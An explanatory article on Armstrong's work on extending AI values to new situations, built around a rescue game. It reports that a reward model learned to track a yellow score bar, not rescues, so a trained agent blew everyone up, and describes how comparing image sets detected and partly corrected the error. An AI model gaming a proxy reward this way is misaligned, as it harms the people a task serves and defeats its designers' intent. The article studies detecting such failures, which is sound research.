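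Armstrong thinks extending values to new situations is harder than learning facts. Scientists could test the idea of a vital force by experiment and drop it when it stopped being useful. A system meant to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because it has become awkward. It has to work out what the word should cover now, and experiments can't settle that. A system can also know what people want without pursuing it, so Armstrong wants a method that developers can build directly into its goals.

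He accepts that the same methods would probably make AI systems more capable, and argues for developing them early, while systems are weaker. He also favours developing them through a company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. The evidence for the idea is still thin and, apart from the CoinRun result, comes mainly from another small game.

In this game, people fleeing danger enter on the left, and the player has to get them off the screen on the right by drilling through obstacles. The player can also blow up the person in front, which clears some obstacles but kills that person and anyone nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar, and each explosion brings up a large yellow frowning face to discourage the player from causing another.

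Armstrong trained a reward model on recordings of human play. It recognised rescues in held-out recordings almost perfectly. But it had mostly learned to detect the score bar getting longer, and the frowning face covered the bar with even more yellow. An agent trained to maximise this reward blew everybody up. The held-out recordings couldn't have revealed the problem, because they came from people who had played properly.

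To detect the error, the system compared about 400 images of the agent's high-scoring moments with a similar number from the human recordings. A classifier learned to tell them apart almost immediately, and much faster than it learned to tell one group of levels from another. This kind of comparison produces fewer false alarms than flagging single inputs because it uses hundreds of cases at once. The difference doesn't prove there is an error, since the agent might have found a better way of rescuing people. One option is then to show a person both sets of images and ask whether both deserve a high reward.

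Armstrong instead had the system continue without help. It learned a second reward function that treated the agent's high-scoring moments as failures. An agent trained on this function drilled constantly and saved nearly everyone, and its best moments looked like those in the recordings. Agents that guarded against the worse of the two reward functions did the same. Agents trained on an equal mixture of the two did much worse, and their training was unstable, because half of the reward still favoured explosions.

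Another researcher who reran the experiment found that the second reward function had corrected the agent's behaviour without learning what a rescue was. It still gave a high score when the bar got longer and nobody had escaped, and almost none when somebody escaped and the bar stayed the same. Adding more failures didn't help, because every rescue in the agent's own play lengthens the bar. Adding as few as 40 edited images of a rescue with the bar frozen, labelled as successes, did help, but somebody had to know that the bar was the problem to make those images.
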